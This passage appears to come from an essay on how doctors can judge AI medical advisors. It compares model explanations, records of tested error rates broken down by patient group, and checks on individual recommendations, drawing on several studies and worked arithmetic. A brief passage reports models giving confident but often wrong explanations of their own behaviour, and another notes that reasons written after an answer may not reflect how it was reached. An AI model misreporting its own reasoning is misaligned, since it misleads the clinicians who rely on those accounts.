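Another company's model has no access to how GPT-5.2 reached its answer, so it can only offer general reasons, such as that heart disease becomes more common with age. If general reasons supply about nine tenths of the benefit of explanations, a cardiologist may gain much less than the predictors did, because she already knows those reasons. Nobody has tested this on cardiologists, but it fits the predictors' results, in which the strongest model gained less from seeing explanations than the weakest. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, while Qwen 3 32B, the weakest, improved from 65.0 to 76.9 percent.

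Part of the benefit also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict a change in the answer too often, which doctors may not share. When the model's answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 39 percent of the time without explanations and 20 percent with them. A doctor who has just seen the advisor clear one man may be more inclined to expect the same answer for the next.

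Mayne and colleagues see the small remaining advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage appeared in all five families, so it probably wasn't due to chance. A different experiment found no sign of such knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted its own answers only as well as the other model predicted them. Both results could be correct, because one experiment tested written explanations and the other tested yes-or-no predictions after training. For a clinician, the dispute matters less than the size of the advantage, which was at most 4.3 percentage points of NSG.

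### People became more confident than accurate

Almost all of these results come from language models predicting other language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 human volunteers instead. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

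Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, about 14 more correct predictions in 700. In Mayne and colleagues' terms, that is an NSG of about 5 percent. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase in confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time, and the study was too small to measure a minor gain in accuracy reliably. Even so, a doctor who reacted the same way would feel far surer of what the advisor would do while being hardly any better at predicting it.

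The language models that Hong and Roth used as predictors improved much more, by about 15 percentage points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker. On the questions the volunteers also answered, the models' predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but on the narrower task of deciding what an explanation logically implies. Models seem to be a poor substitute for people when the task is to predict what another model will do. The NSG figures of 11 to 37 percent may therefore overstate what a human reader would gain.

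The volunteers also wrote down how they had made their predictions. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that the volunteer could apply directly to the follow-up question. They helped less when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed. One volunteer read an explanation that relied on all conditions being right, and wrote that they were "not sure" whether the model would give the same answer after one condition changed. Explanations sometimes misled volunteers by drawing attention to a detail that did not affect the model's next answer. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, and abandoned a correct prediction.

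If the same is true of doctors, they should find it easier to anticipate an advisor that writes "at his age, a flat ST segment is not enough for a diagnosis" than one that lists every reassuring finding. But the volunteers worked on general-knowledge questions, and the trials with clinicians have mostly measured their decisions, not how well they could predict the advisor.

### The form of the explanation

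In June 2026, the same researchers compared several kinds of explanation on one task in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). They had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and asked GPT-5 mini to predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. The models wrote some of the explanations themselves. For the others, software removed or altered parts of the passage, measured how the model's answer changed, and put the most influential part into a sentence template. This second kind is the closest text equivalent of a heatmap.

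| What the predictor saw | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's reasons, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

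When a doctor asks a chatbot to justify an answer, she gets reasons written after the answer. Such reasons helped much less than pointing to the right sentence, and rewording the influential text into smoother prose removed most of its value. Readable explanations are therefore not necessarily informative, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues found about plausibility.

The evidence does not yet justify having medical advisors display their step-by-step reasoning. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen models, short explanations written for users were more helpful than the reasoning, which was about five times as long. Chen and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two. The Wikipedia task may have favoured reasoning because each new question was about the same passage. In one example, the reasoning revealed that the passage didn't mention the institution being asked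 about, so the predictor learned something about the passage but little about the model. Another model's reasoning again provided much of the benefit. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24 points, and about the other two models by an average of 18.

### Medical advice in prose

Doctors who consult a chatbot usually get several sentences of advice, and no one could predict the exact wording. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's explanation lets a reader predict the main points of its advice on similar questions. They took questions that patients had sent to a Taiwanese health website and had GPT-4 Turbo suggest what to do and explain its suggestions. They then gave it variants of the questions that shared the details it had called important, and checked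 whether it repeated its suggestions.

Only 51 to 59 percent of the expected medical suggestions appeared, compared with 81 to 89 percent of the expected points when the task was to summarise news stories. The medical explanations also applied to a narrower range of cases, with a generality of 0.20 to 0.26, against about 0.5 for news. A larger, automated version of the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3 gave similar results, with 46 to 66 percent of the expected medical suggestions appearing.

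The researchers suggest that medical advice is hard to anticipate because one added detail can rightly change it. A model might advise someone who gets chest pain during exercise to warm up and exercise more gently. If the person adds that they have just started taking a supplement with a lot of caffeine, the model might tell them to stop taking the supplement. The second answer would be reasonable, but an explanation of the first would not have prepared anyone for it, so a low score here doesn't mean that the advice was bad.

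The score is also rough. The language model used to split the explanations into separate points split only 17 of 30 medical explanations correctly, and only 52 of the 90 medical variants contained all the required details. The annotators were students without medical training, and the study included no comparison with predictions made without an explanation. Limpijankit and colleagues doubt that the method suits tasks that depend so heavily on medical knowledge. But when they had the model answer the variants with its own earlier explanation in view, every expected point appeared, which suggests that the low scores were not just a result of how they were measured. Of these experiments, this one most resembles how doctors use chatbots, and it gives the least support for relying on explanations.

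Developers might be able to train models to explain themselves better, although the first attempts have had limited success. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helped a predictor, but improved predictions about ordinary variants by only about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations of surprising behaviour in real chatbot conversations. The models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the model's answer.

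A doctor who wants to know how the advisor would answer for an older man can simply change the age in her message and ask again. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who can use a model can likewise run the altered prompts in their own test. But this works only for differences the doctor thinks to try, so an explanation could be more valuable when it names something she would not have thought of. In one of their cases, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts when two of its variables were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Few people would have guessed that the names mattered, and it took a series of experiments on the model to find out.

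## The case for a record of tested behaviour

Experiments can show that a model misreads code with certain variable names even if nobody knows why. People who favour a record of tested behaviour think doctors need the same kind of knowledge about their AI advisors. Testers run an advisor on cases whose diagnoses they already know, count its mistakes and tell doctors where it made them. The count is just as informative if the advisor explains itself badly or not at all.

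### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century and are still not certain how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge AI the same way, by whether tests show that it works. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) disagree with him, but they quote his warning that a blanket preference for simpler models "is simply a lethal prejudice" unless it brings patients some other benefit.

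Suppose a hospital can choose between a model that doctors can read, which misdiagnoses 6 patients in 100, and an opaque one that misdiagnoses 5. The readable model will produce 10 more wrong diagnoses for every 1,000 patients. By London's argument, anyone who prefers it has to show that its readability prevents at least as much harm as those extra errors cause.

Convincing explanations have misled doctors before. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back. The theory was plausible and easy to understand, but clinical trials showed that it was false.

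Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that explanations offer "false hope" in health care. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general. But they argue that a doctor deciding about one patient often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense for that patient, and so falls back on intuition. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, for instance, the doctor doesn't know whether the software recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who say after-the-fact explanations give people "ersatz understanding".

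In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population it learned from. She would keep explanations for auditors, who can use them to look for flaws and biases across many cases.

### Reliability as a ground for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what could justify a doctor in believing an advisor's answer. A second program could show which variables led to the answer, but the doctor would then need a reason to believe that it describes the first program correctly. The second program is also complicated and may leave out variables that matter. Adding a third program to explain the second would raise the same question.

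They avoid this regress by looking for evidence outside the software. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor may believe a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff can be justified in trusting its doses without being able to follow the calculation.

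Four kinds of evidence can show that a system is reliable. Developers can compare its output with known solutions and experimental data, and they can check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is a by-product of a simplification. The other two kinds are the system's history of successes and failures in use and the judgement of experts. A track record supplies only the comparisons and the history, so reliabilism asks for somewhat more than a count of past mistakes.

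The regress argument shows that testing is more basic than explaining, but not that explanations are worthless. Testers can check an explanation from the outside too, with a simulation test. If a good record justifies trust in dose-AI, it should also justify trust in an explanation that has passed such a test.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma treat transparency as dispensable in one passage and as "necessary, although not sufficient" in another. Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Response to our reviewers* that reliabilism is a genuine alternative to transparency. They add that trust comes in degrees and that their list of evidence can be extended, for example with a measure of how uncertain the system is about each answer.

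They also accept that a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both may believe the prediction, and the algorithm's record can't show which of them is right.

### Replies from defenders of explanation

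Cinà and colleagues argue that testing and explanation are compatible. They think every medical AI should be thoroughly tested, and that whether it also needs explanations depends on what it is for. Because trials are slow and expensive and often leave out the kinds of patients doctors see, developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before starting a trial.

They also think the objection about the kidney applies mainly to images, because a doctor can interpret an entry in a health record, such as blood glucose, but not a single pixel. If an explanation cites glucose and body mass index, she can consider whether those are sensible reasons. This is a fair point about verifying advice, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. Chen and colleagues found that plausible explanations were no better than implausible ones for predicting a model's answers.

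The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. Cinà and colleagues note that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because someone who understands the machine can guard against its failures. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information, and even an algorithm that stays the same can go out of date.

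The most serious objection, from Hatherley and colleagues, is that an accurate advisor may not improve patients' health. The effect on patients depends on what doctors do with the advice, and experts often reject software they find opaque, especially after seeing it make a mistake. A less accurate advisor that doctors understand could therefore do more good.

A less accurate advisor could lead to better decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors are right for 80 percent of patients on their own, and whether they follow an advisor doesn't depend on whether it is right. If an opaque advisor is right for 95 percent of patients but doctors follow it only half the time, they will be right for 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5 percent. If a readable advisor is right for 90 percent and doctors follow it nine times in ten, they will be right for 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89 percent.

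Hatherley and colleagues offer this as a possibility but cite no trial in which it happened. If they are right, testers should count the mistakes doctors make when using the advisor as well as those the advisor makes alone. The result would still be a record of tested behaviour, and it would have to show that explanations help. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends comparing how well people catch errors when they see the same AI predictions with and without explanations.

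Hatherley and colleagues also doubt that hospitals usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, as medical data often do. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote counts models that are readable by design as a third option, alongside explanation and reliabilism. Such models could remove London's trade-off for a risk score, but not for a chatbot, which nobody can read in this way. A readable model still needs testing, because people can overlook its mistakes, as they did with the apartment price formula.

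### What an error-free run proves

A doctor who has seen an advisor handle 30 patients without a mistake can't rule out that it is wrong about one in 20 patients like hers. If an advisor is wrong about a share *p* of such patients, the chance that it gets *n* in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An advisor that is wrong about one patient in 20 therefore has a 21 percent chance of getting through 30 patients without a mistake, because 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

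To find out what she can rule out, she can look for the error rate at which an error-free run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95 percent upper bound. If the true error rate were higher, a run this good would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

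| Patients in a row without an error | 95 percent upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

After 30 patients without an error, the advisor could still be wrong about nearly one in ten. A clinician needs about 300 error-free patients before she can put the error rate below 1 percent, or about 470 if the advisor makes one mistake. The advisor may be much better than these worst-case rates, but a few good weeks are weak evidence that it is.

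The calculation also assumes that she learns the right answer for every patient, which she often won't. If she finds out about only half of the advisor's mistakes, the bound after 30 patients doubles to 19 percent. Some mistakes are almost impossible to notice. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a patient who has surgery for a tumour that would never have become dangerous. The patient recovers, and nobody can tell that the operation was unnecessary.

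A record can also mislead when a disease is rare. If 3 percent of a doctor's patients have the disease, an advisor that always answers "no" has a 40 percent chance of being right about 30 patients in a row, even though it can't detect the disease. So a useful record counts patients with the disease separately from patients without it.

Even a large and accurate record applies only to the question the testers asked. In a well-known case, a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This was correct for past patients, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment protected them. A test against past deaths would have confirmed the prediction, but a hospital that used it to choose which patients to send home would have endangered people with asthma. In this case, examining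 what the network had learned was more useful than its score. Explanations can also obscure the problem, because clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause, as *To explain or not to explain?* warns.

### How an average hides a group

Suppose an advisor makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 patients, which gives it an accuracy of 95 percent. Forty of the patients have advanced kidney disease, and it is wrong about 12 of them. Its accuracy is therefore 70 percent for these patients and about 96 percent for everyone else. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will trust the advisor far too much with patients who have advanced kidney disease and slightly too little with the rest.

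A clinician needs a record of where an AI advisor fails. Doctors already use such records for drugs. They generally avoid giving aspirin to children with viral infections because researchers comparing sick and healthy children linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. Doctors could act on that link without knowing how aspirin contributes to the illness. The comparison with aspirin therefore supports breaking down an AI advisor's record by kind of patient, since a single success rate would not show where it fails.

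Whether the doctor should ignore the advisor's advice on the 40 kidney patients depends on how accurate she is without it. If she would be right about 34 of them on her own, ignoring the advice reduces the mistakes from 12 to 6. If she would be right about only 24, ignoring it raises the mistakes to 16, so even a poor advisor helps her. The pathologists had the same difficulty using the prostate cancer tool's performance figures.

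A detailed record also takes a lot of testing. With only 40 patients in the group, the advisor's true error rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 47 percent. To show that an advisor is wrong about fewer than 1 percent of patients with advanced kidney disease, testers would need to try it on about 300 of them without it making a mistake. If these patients make up 4 percent of all patients, that means testing the advisor on about 7,500 people. Testing ten groups of that size to the same standard would require about 300 patients from each.

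### Which failures people can learn

An AI's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that people worked best with an AI when this boundary was simple to describe and the AI failed predictably, according to *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023).

How easily a clinician can describe the patients an AI advisor gets wrong is separate from how consistently the advisor gets them wrong. "Wrong about men over sixty" is a simpler description than "wrong about men over sixty who have diabetes or kidney disease but don't take a beta blocker". Either could fit an advisor that is wrong about every such patient, or one that is wrong about a third of them with no visible pattern. In the second case, a doctor who knows the description perfectly still can't tell which third.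 Most descriptions of an advisor's errors in medicine are probably like this, so they only give her a reason to be more careful with a group of patients.

Cabrera and colleagues tested whether telling people about the boundary directly helps. They recruited 225 crowd workers, and each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, and some saw answers from an AI they believed was 90 percent accurate. Others saw the same AI's answers along with behaviour descriptions, which are short statements of how the AI performs on one kind of case. For example, when a participant reached a type of bird that the AI often got wrong, a line of text gave the AI's accuracy for that type.

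The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could decide where it failed. Each participant saw 30 cases.

| Cases | Number | AI answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 20 | 95% |
| First difficult group, such as wrens | 5 | 40% |
| Second difficult group, such as woodpeckers | 5 | 20% |

People who used the AI with descriptions classified birds and reviews significantly more accurately than people working alone, with a gain of between 6 and 22 percentage points for reviews and between 0 and 16 for birds. Accuracy did not differ significantly for satellite images, which people could already classify with about 90 percent accuracy. For a doctor who already has an advisor, the most relevant comparison is between the AI with and without descriptions, and adding them did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the tasks.

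The results for the second group of birds show that, at their best, descriptions can protect people from bad advice. People working alone could tell the two woodpecker species apart reasonably well. Those who saw the AI's answers trusted them and did significantly worse, but those who also saw the warning did about as well as people working alone.

The fake-review task shows that describing an AI's errors doesn't always help people correct them. The AI was right about only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so anyone who reversed its verdicts on these would have been right four times out of five. Participants who saw the one-in-five figure judged these reviews no better than participants who didn't. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that they didn't know what to do with the warning, since people are poor at spotting fake reviews. A doctor who learns that her advisor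 is unreliable for a rare disease she has never treated may not know what to do either.

People who saw the descriptions trusted the AI about as much as people who saw only its answers, and found it about as helpful. The reverse happened with the sepsis model, where explanations raised clinicians' ratings but left their choices unchanged. This is another reason not to judge an aid by how much users like it.

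Some participants worked out for themselves where the AI tended to fail. One who had seen no descriptions noticed that the AI usually got the main type of bird right but could confuse closely related species. That rule covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers, and would extend to species the participant had not yet seen. But the mock AI made 8 mistakes in 30 cases, nearly all in two groups. A doctor whose advisor is wrong about one patient in 20 would take much longer to notice a pattern.

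### Teaching people when to rely on an AI

Developers can teach people where an AI is reliable before they use it, instead of showing a warning with each case. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), participants worked through nine examples chosen to reveal an AI's strengths and weaknesses compared with their own. For each, they answered the question or left it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction. They also saw two similar examples and wrote a sentence about what the cases had in common.

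Only half of the participants described the groups accurately. Those who did performed significantly better afterwards, though this may be because they were more attentive to begin with. Since the other half could not describe the pattern even after lessons designed to reveal it, doctors are unlikely to pick it up reliably from the patients they happen to see.

In a follow-up, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software find and describe the groups. It works in four steps:

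1. The researchers record how people answer a set of cases alone, and when they rely on the AI.
2. The software converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, and searches for clusters where people would do better by relying on the AI more, or less, than they do.
3. A language model describes each cluster in words. The software then looks for cases inside the cluster that the description fits badly and cases outside the cluster that it fits well, and the language model revises the description.
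4. Each cluster becomes a lesson. The learner tries a case from it, sees the correct answer, and then reads the description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI are on such cases.

The third step makes the descriptions more specific. For pictures that all contained apples, the language model wrote "fruit" when it saw only those pictures, and "apple" when it could compare them with others. A description such as "often wrong about older patients" may be too vague in the same way if the advisor does well with most older patients and is wrong only about those with kidney disease.

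Mozannar and colleagues tried the lessons on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. On average, people judged about 72 percent of the photographs correctly, and the AI about 78 percent. The lessons raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2 percent compared with no lessons. The lessons also gave people practice with feedback, which may account for some of that gain.

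In the second task, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which answered about 69 percent of them correctly. The researchers deliberately included subjects in which it did much better or much worse than average, so people could have benefited from learning where to trust it, but the lessons had no effect. When people got no lessons and saw only a recommendation beside each question to use or ignore the AI, they did worse than without the recommendations. Part of the reason may be that someone told to ignore the AI on a question about an unfamiliar subject can only guess.

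None of these experiments involved clinicians. The closest evidence from medicine is the small, after-the-fact comparison in which pathologists who mentioned the rule about the prostate cancer tool's lowest grade did better than those who didn't. Together, the experiments suggest that a description of where an AI fails can help people who can do the task without it.

### Choosing the kind of patient

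Every patient belongs to many groups, and an advisor may have a different record in each. The heart disease data have 13 features. If each feature had only two values, a tester defining a group could require one value, require the other or ignore the feature, which gives 3¹³ = 1,594,323 possible groups. Any one patient would belong to 2¹³ = 8,192 of them. Philosophers and statisticians call the problem of choosing which group to use the "reference class problem", and it has no general solution.

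Searching through many groups produces false alarms. If an advisor is wrong about 5 percent of patients of every kind, it will make five or more mistakes in a group of 40 about one time in 20 by chance. A tester who examines 100 such groups can therefore expect about five of them to show an accuracy of 87.5 percent or less, even though the advisor is no worse for those groups than for the others. Chance would produce a result as bad as the 12 mistakes among the 40 kidney patients less than once in a million groups. For weaker patterns, the tester should check the group again on new patients.

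The group of tested patients that most closely matches a doctor's own patient is usually the smallest. Suppose the man in his sixties also has diabetes. The advisor was right about 90 percent of 400 men over sixty, 75 percent of 120 patients with diabetes, and all 10 of the men over sixty with diabetes. The last group fits him best, but ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with an error rate of up to 26 percent, so the doctor can't dismiss the worrying figure for diabetes. Statisticians would usually combine the narrow group's results with those of a broader group, giving the narrow group more weight as it grows, but someone still has to choose the broader group.

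Software can't yet make these choices dependably. But it can group cases by similarity, so it can also be used for a chatbot, which has no fixed list of features. Mozannar and colleagues planted artificial strengths and weaknesses in three sets of data and measured how closely the software's groups matched them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, their method scored between 0.02 and 0.17, and three rival methods scored between 0.01 and 0.11. The groups their method found in real data could still reduce mistakes, but they did not necessarily reflect the true pattern of the AI's failures.

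For now, choosing which failures to describe depends partly on medical judgement. Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing failures that are easy to remember, that users can act on, and that are either common or dangerous. They limit the number because people begin to ignore constant warnings. A known gap in what the advisor takes into account is a good place to start. For example, testers of CORONET could have looked at patients with complications of cancer treatment before anyone had counted its errors.

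The doctor must also be able to recognise the group without already knowing the answer. Mozannar and colleagues told participants, among other things, that the AI was only 62 percent accurate on pictures with one to four traffic lights. Participants could hardly use this, because they were trying to find out whether a picture contained a traffic light. "Often misses small tumours" has the same flaw, because a doctor can't know that her patient has a small tumour until someone finds it. "Often misses tumours in dense breast tissue" is more useful, since she can see the density on the scan. So is "often wrong when it answers 'no tumour' for a patient with a lump", because she can feel the lump and already has the AI's answer.

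A single doctor will rarely see enough patients of one kind to learn for herself where the advisor is reliable. If she sees two people with advanced kidney disease a week, she will need almost three years to reach 300, and the supplier may have replaced the software by then. A hospital could pool the results of all its doctors, provided that someone records the advisor's recommendations and each patient's eventual diagnosis.

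## The case for checking each recommendation, and what regulators require

A doctor who can check each recommendation may not need to know how often the advisor is wrong about patients like hers. If it suggests a drug for someone with advanced kidney disease, she can find the latest kidney results in the chart, look up the dose limits and decide whether the suggestion fits. She can do this even if nobody tested the advisor on such patients, and even if the reasons it gave aren't the ones that produced the suggestion.

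This approach suits chatbots, whose failures are hard to record, but it works only if doctors can check the advice without much effort.

### Which advice a doctor can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Its main example is an AI that draws a path through a maze. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can follow a drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, the person has to trust the AI's answer that a path exists or solve the maze herself.

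For a single decision, they think it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful. The AI may have found its path through a maze by some method it doesn't describe, but the path still leads to the exit. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

If checking is easy and reliable, even a poor advisor is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80 percent of the time on her own and has help from an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. She accepts the AI's answer when she can see that it is correct, and otherwise works out her own:

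0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.99. Both results assume that she never misjudges an answer and that she does as well as usual on the cases the AI gets wrong, though those cases may be harder than average.

Fok and Weld also compiled 29 results from studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, where the explanation did not allow verification, 21 showed no such improvement. In the remaining three, people improved just as they did when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

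The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the studies' results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks. The only clinical study on the list is the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, which Fok and Weld count as a failure even though nobody knows the right treatment for those patients.

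Medical advice seldom comes with an explanation that proves it right. An advisor can give a good reason for a wrong answer, such as citing a normal ECG as evidence against heart disease in a man who has it. If it gives a bad reason for a right answer, the doctor may reject the answer or, at best, have to start from scratch. Predictions are even harder to check, because whether a patient will die within a year depends partly on things nobody can know yet.

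Some advice is easier to check. A doctor can quickly compare a warning about two drugs with their labels, or look at a spot that software has marked on an image. But many checks can show that the AI's answer is wrong without showing what the right answer is. If the AI's path through the maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. Similarly, a doctor who finds that a marked spot is harmless still doesn't know whether the software missed a tumour elsewhere.

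An advisor that recommends one treatment over others needs to give a fuller explanation. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the AI has to say which is nearest. To show that its answer is right, the AI has to draw the shortest path to every exit, not just one. They have not tested this, but the medical equivalent would be an advisor that showed how each reasonable treatment compares for the patient. The sepsis tool's ranked list gave only part of that comparison, because it left out how well patients had done on each treatment.

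### An experiment in trauma care

An AI could also help doctors check their own thinking by organising a patient's information, with or without adding a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches with 35 trauma-trained staff, including surgeons and emergency and critical-care doctors, from six US health systems.

The participants worked online through 12 simulated cases based on badly injured children. For each child, they decided whether to give a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure. A recorded voice reported the findings for about 90 seconds, and participants then had 30 seconds left to answer.

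Participants handled three cases without AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as they came in and showed whether the vital signs were normal. In the last six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each decision after the report ended. The AI was simulated, and the researchers made nine of each participant's 12 recommendations right and three wrong. Participants knew that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

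| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Organised information against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so only the comparison between full support and no support gave a clear result. Organised information alone may have helped a lot or not at all. The experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations is better than giving the information alone.

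In the cases with recommendations, participants were right about two thirds of the time. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had followed every recommendation. One reason for the gap is that in 134 of 408 decisions, they had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

Correct recommendations changed more answers than wrong ones. Participants saw a correct recommendation after choosing a wrong answer 66 times, and they corrected their answer 15 times. They saw a wrong recommendation after choosing a right answer 31 times, and they abandoned their answer only twice. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with people judging the advice on its merits. However, the display gave participants little to verify the advice with, and several described the recommendations mainly as a prompt to reconsider. An emergency doctor found this useful even when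 the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think".

The recommendations may have helped less than the overall result suggests. Of the final answers that participants chose while the report was still running, 64 percent were right in the cases with recommendations and 55 percent in the cases with information alone, although the displays worked the same way up to that point. Chance or differences between the cases may explain part of this gap. The comparison is complicated, however, because some of these participants later saw a recommendation and kept their answer.

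Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations. One surgeon trusted colleagues based on knowing how they had trained, and wanted to know how the AI had been trained too.

### When a check is worth its cost

To decide which recommendations to check, a doctor can compare the cost of checking with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *H* the harm from following a wrong one, and *c* the cost of a check, measured in the same units as the harm. If a check catches every error, it is worth making when

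*p* × *H* > *c*

Suppose *H* is 100 and *c* is 1. If the advisor is wrong 2 percent of the time, skipping the check does 2 units of harm on average, so the doctor should check. If it is wrong 0.5 percent of the time, the average harm falls to 0.5 units, and checking isn't worth it. The break-even point is *c*/*H*, or 1 percent.

Real checks are less reliable. If a check catches only half of the errors, the break-even point doubles to 2 percent. Checking can also make a doctor reject good advice. Suppose it catches every error but leads her to reject one correct recommendation in 100, and each rejection does 100 units of harm. When the advisor is wrong 2 percent of the time, the check prevents 2 units of harm but adds 1.98, made up of 1 for the check itself and 0.98 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.98 for the rejected good advice, so it is barely worth making.

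The doctor can't apply the rule without an estimate of *p*, and an overall error rate may lead her to the wrong decision. Suppose an advisor makes 5 errors per 1,000 patients. At that rate, she shouldn't check anyone. But 100 of those 1,000 patients have advanced kidney disease, and the advisor is wrong about 3.2 percent of them and 0.2 percent of the others.

| What the doctor checks | Cost of checking | Expected harm from remaining errors | Total |
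|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Every recommendation | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Only recommendations for kidney patients | 100 | 180 | 280 |

Checking only the kidney patients is by far the best policy, but she would need to know that the advisor does badly on them. Selective checking therefore depends on predicting the advisor's errors, and a detailed track record helps her do that.

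A doctor without such a record can get some warning of the advisor's mistakes by making her own diagnosis first. Suppose she is right about 80 percent of patients on a yes-or-no question, the advisor is right about 98 percent, and her mistakes and the advisor's are unrelated. They will disagree about 212 patients in 1,000, and the advisor will be wrong about 16 of those, or 7.5 percent. They will agree about the other 788, and the advisor will be wrong about 4 of them, or 0.5 percent. With the same costs as before, she should check the advice when they disagree and accept it when they agree.

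The same patients may be difficult for both doctors and software, which would make agreement less reassuring than the calculation suggests. This method also requires the doctor to have a rough idea of how accurate she and the advisor are, and to do the diagnostic work that the advisor might have saved her.

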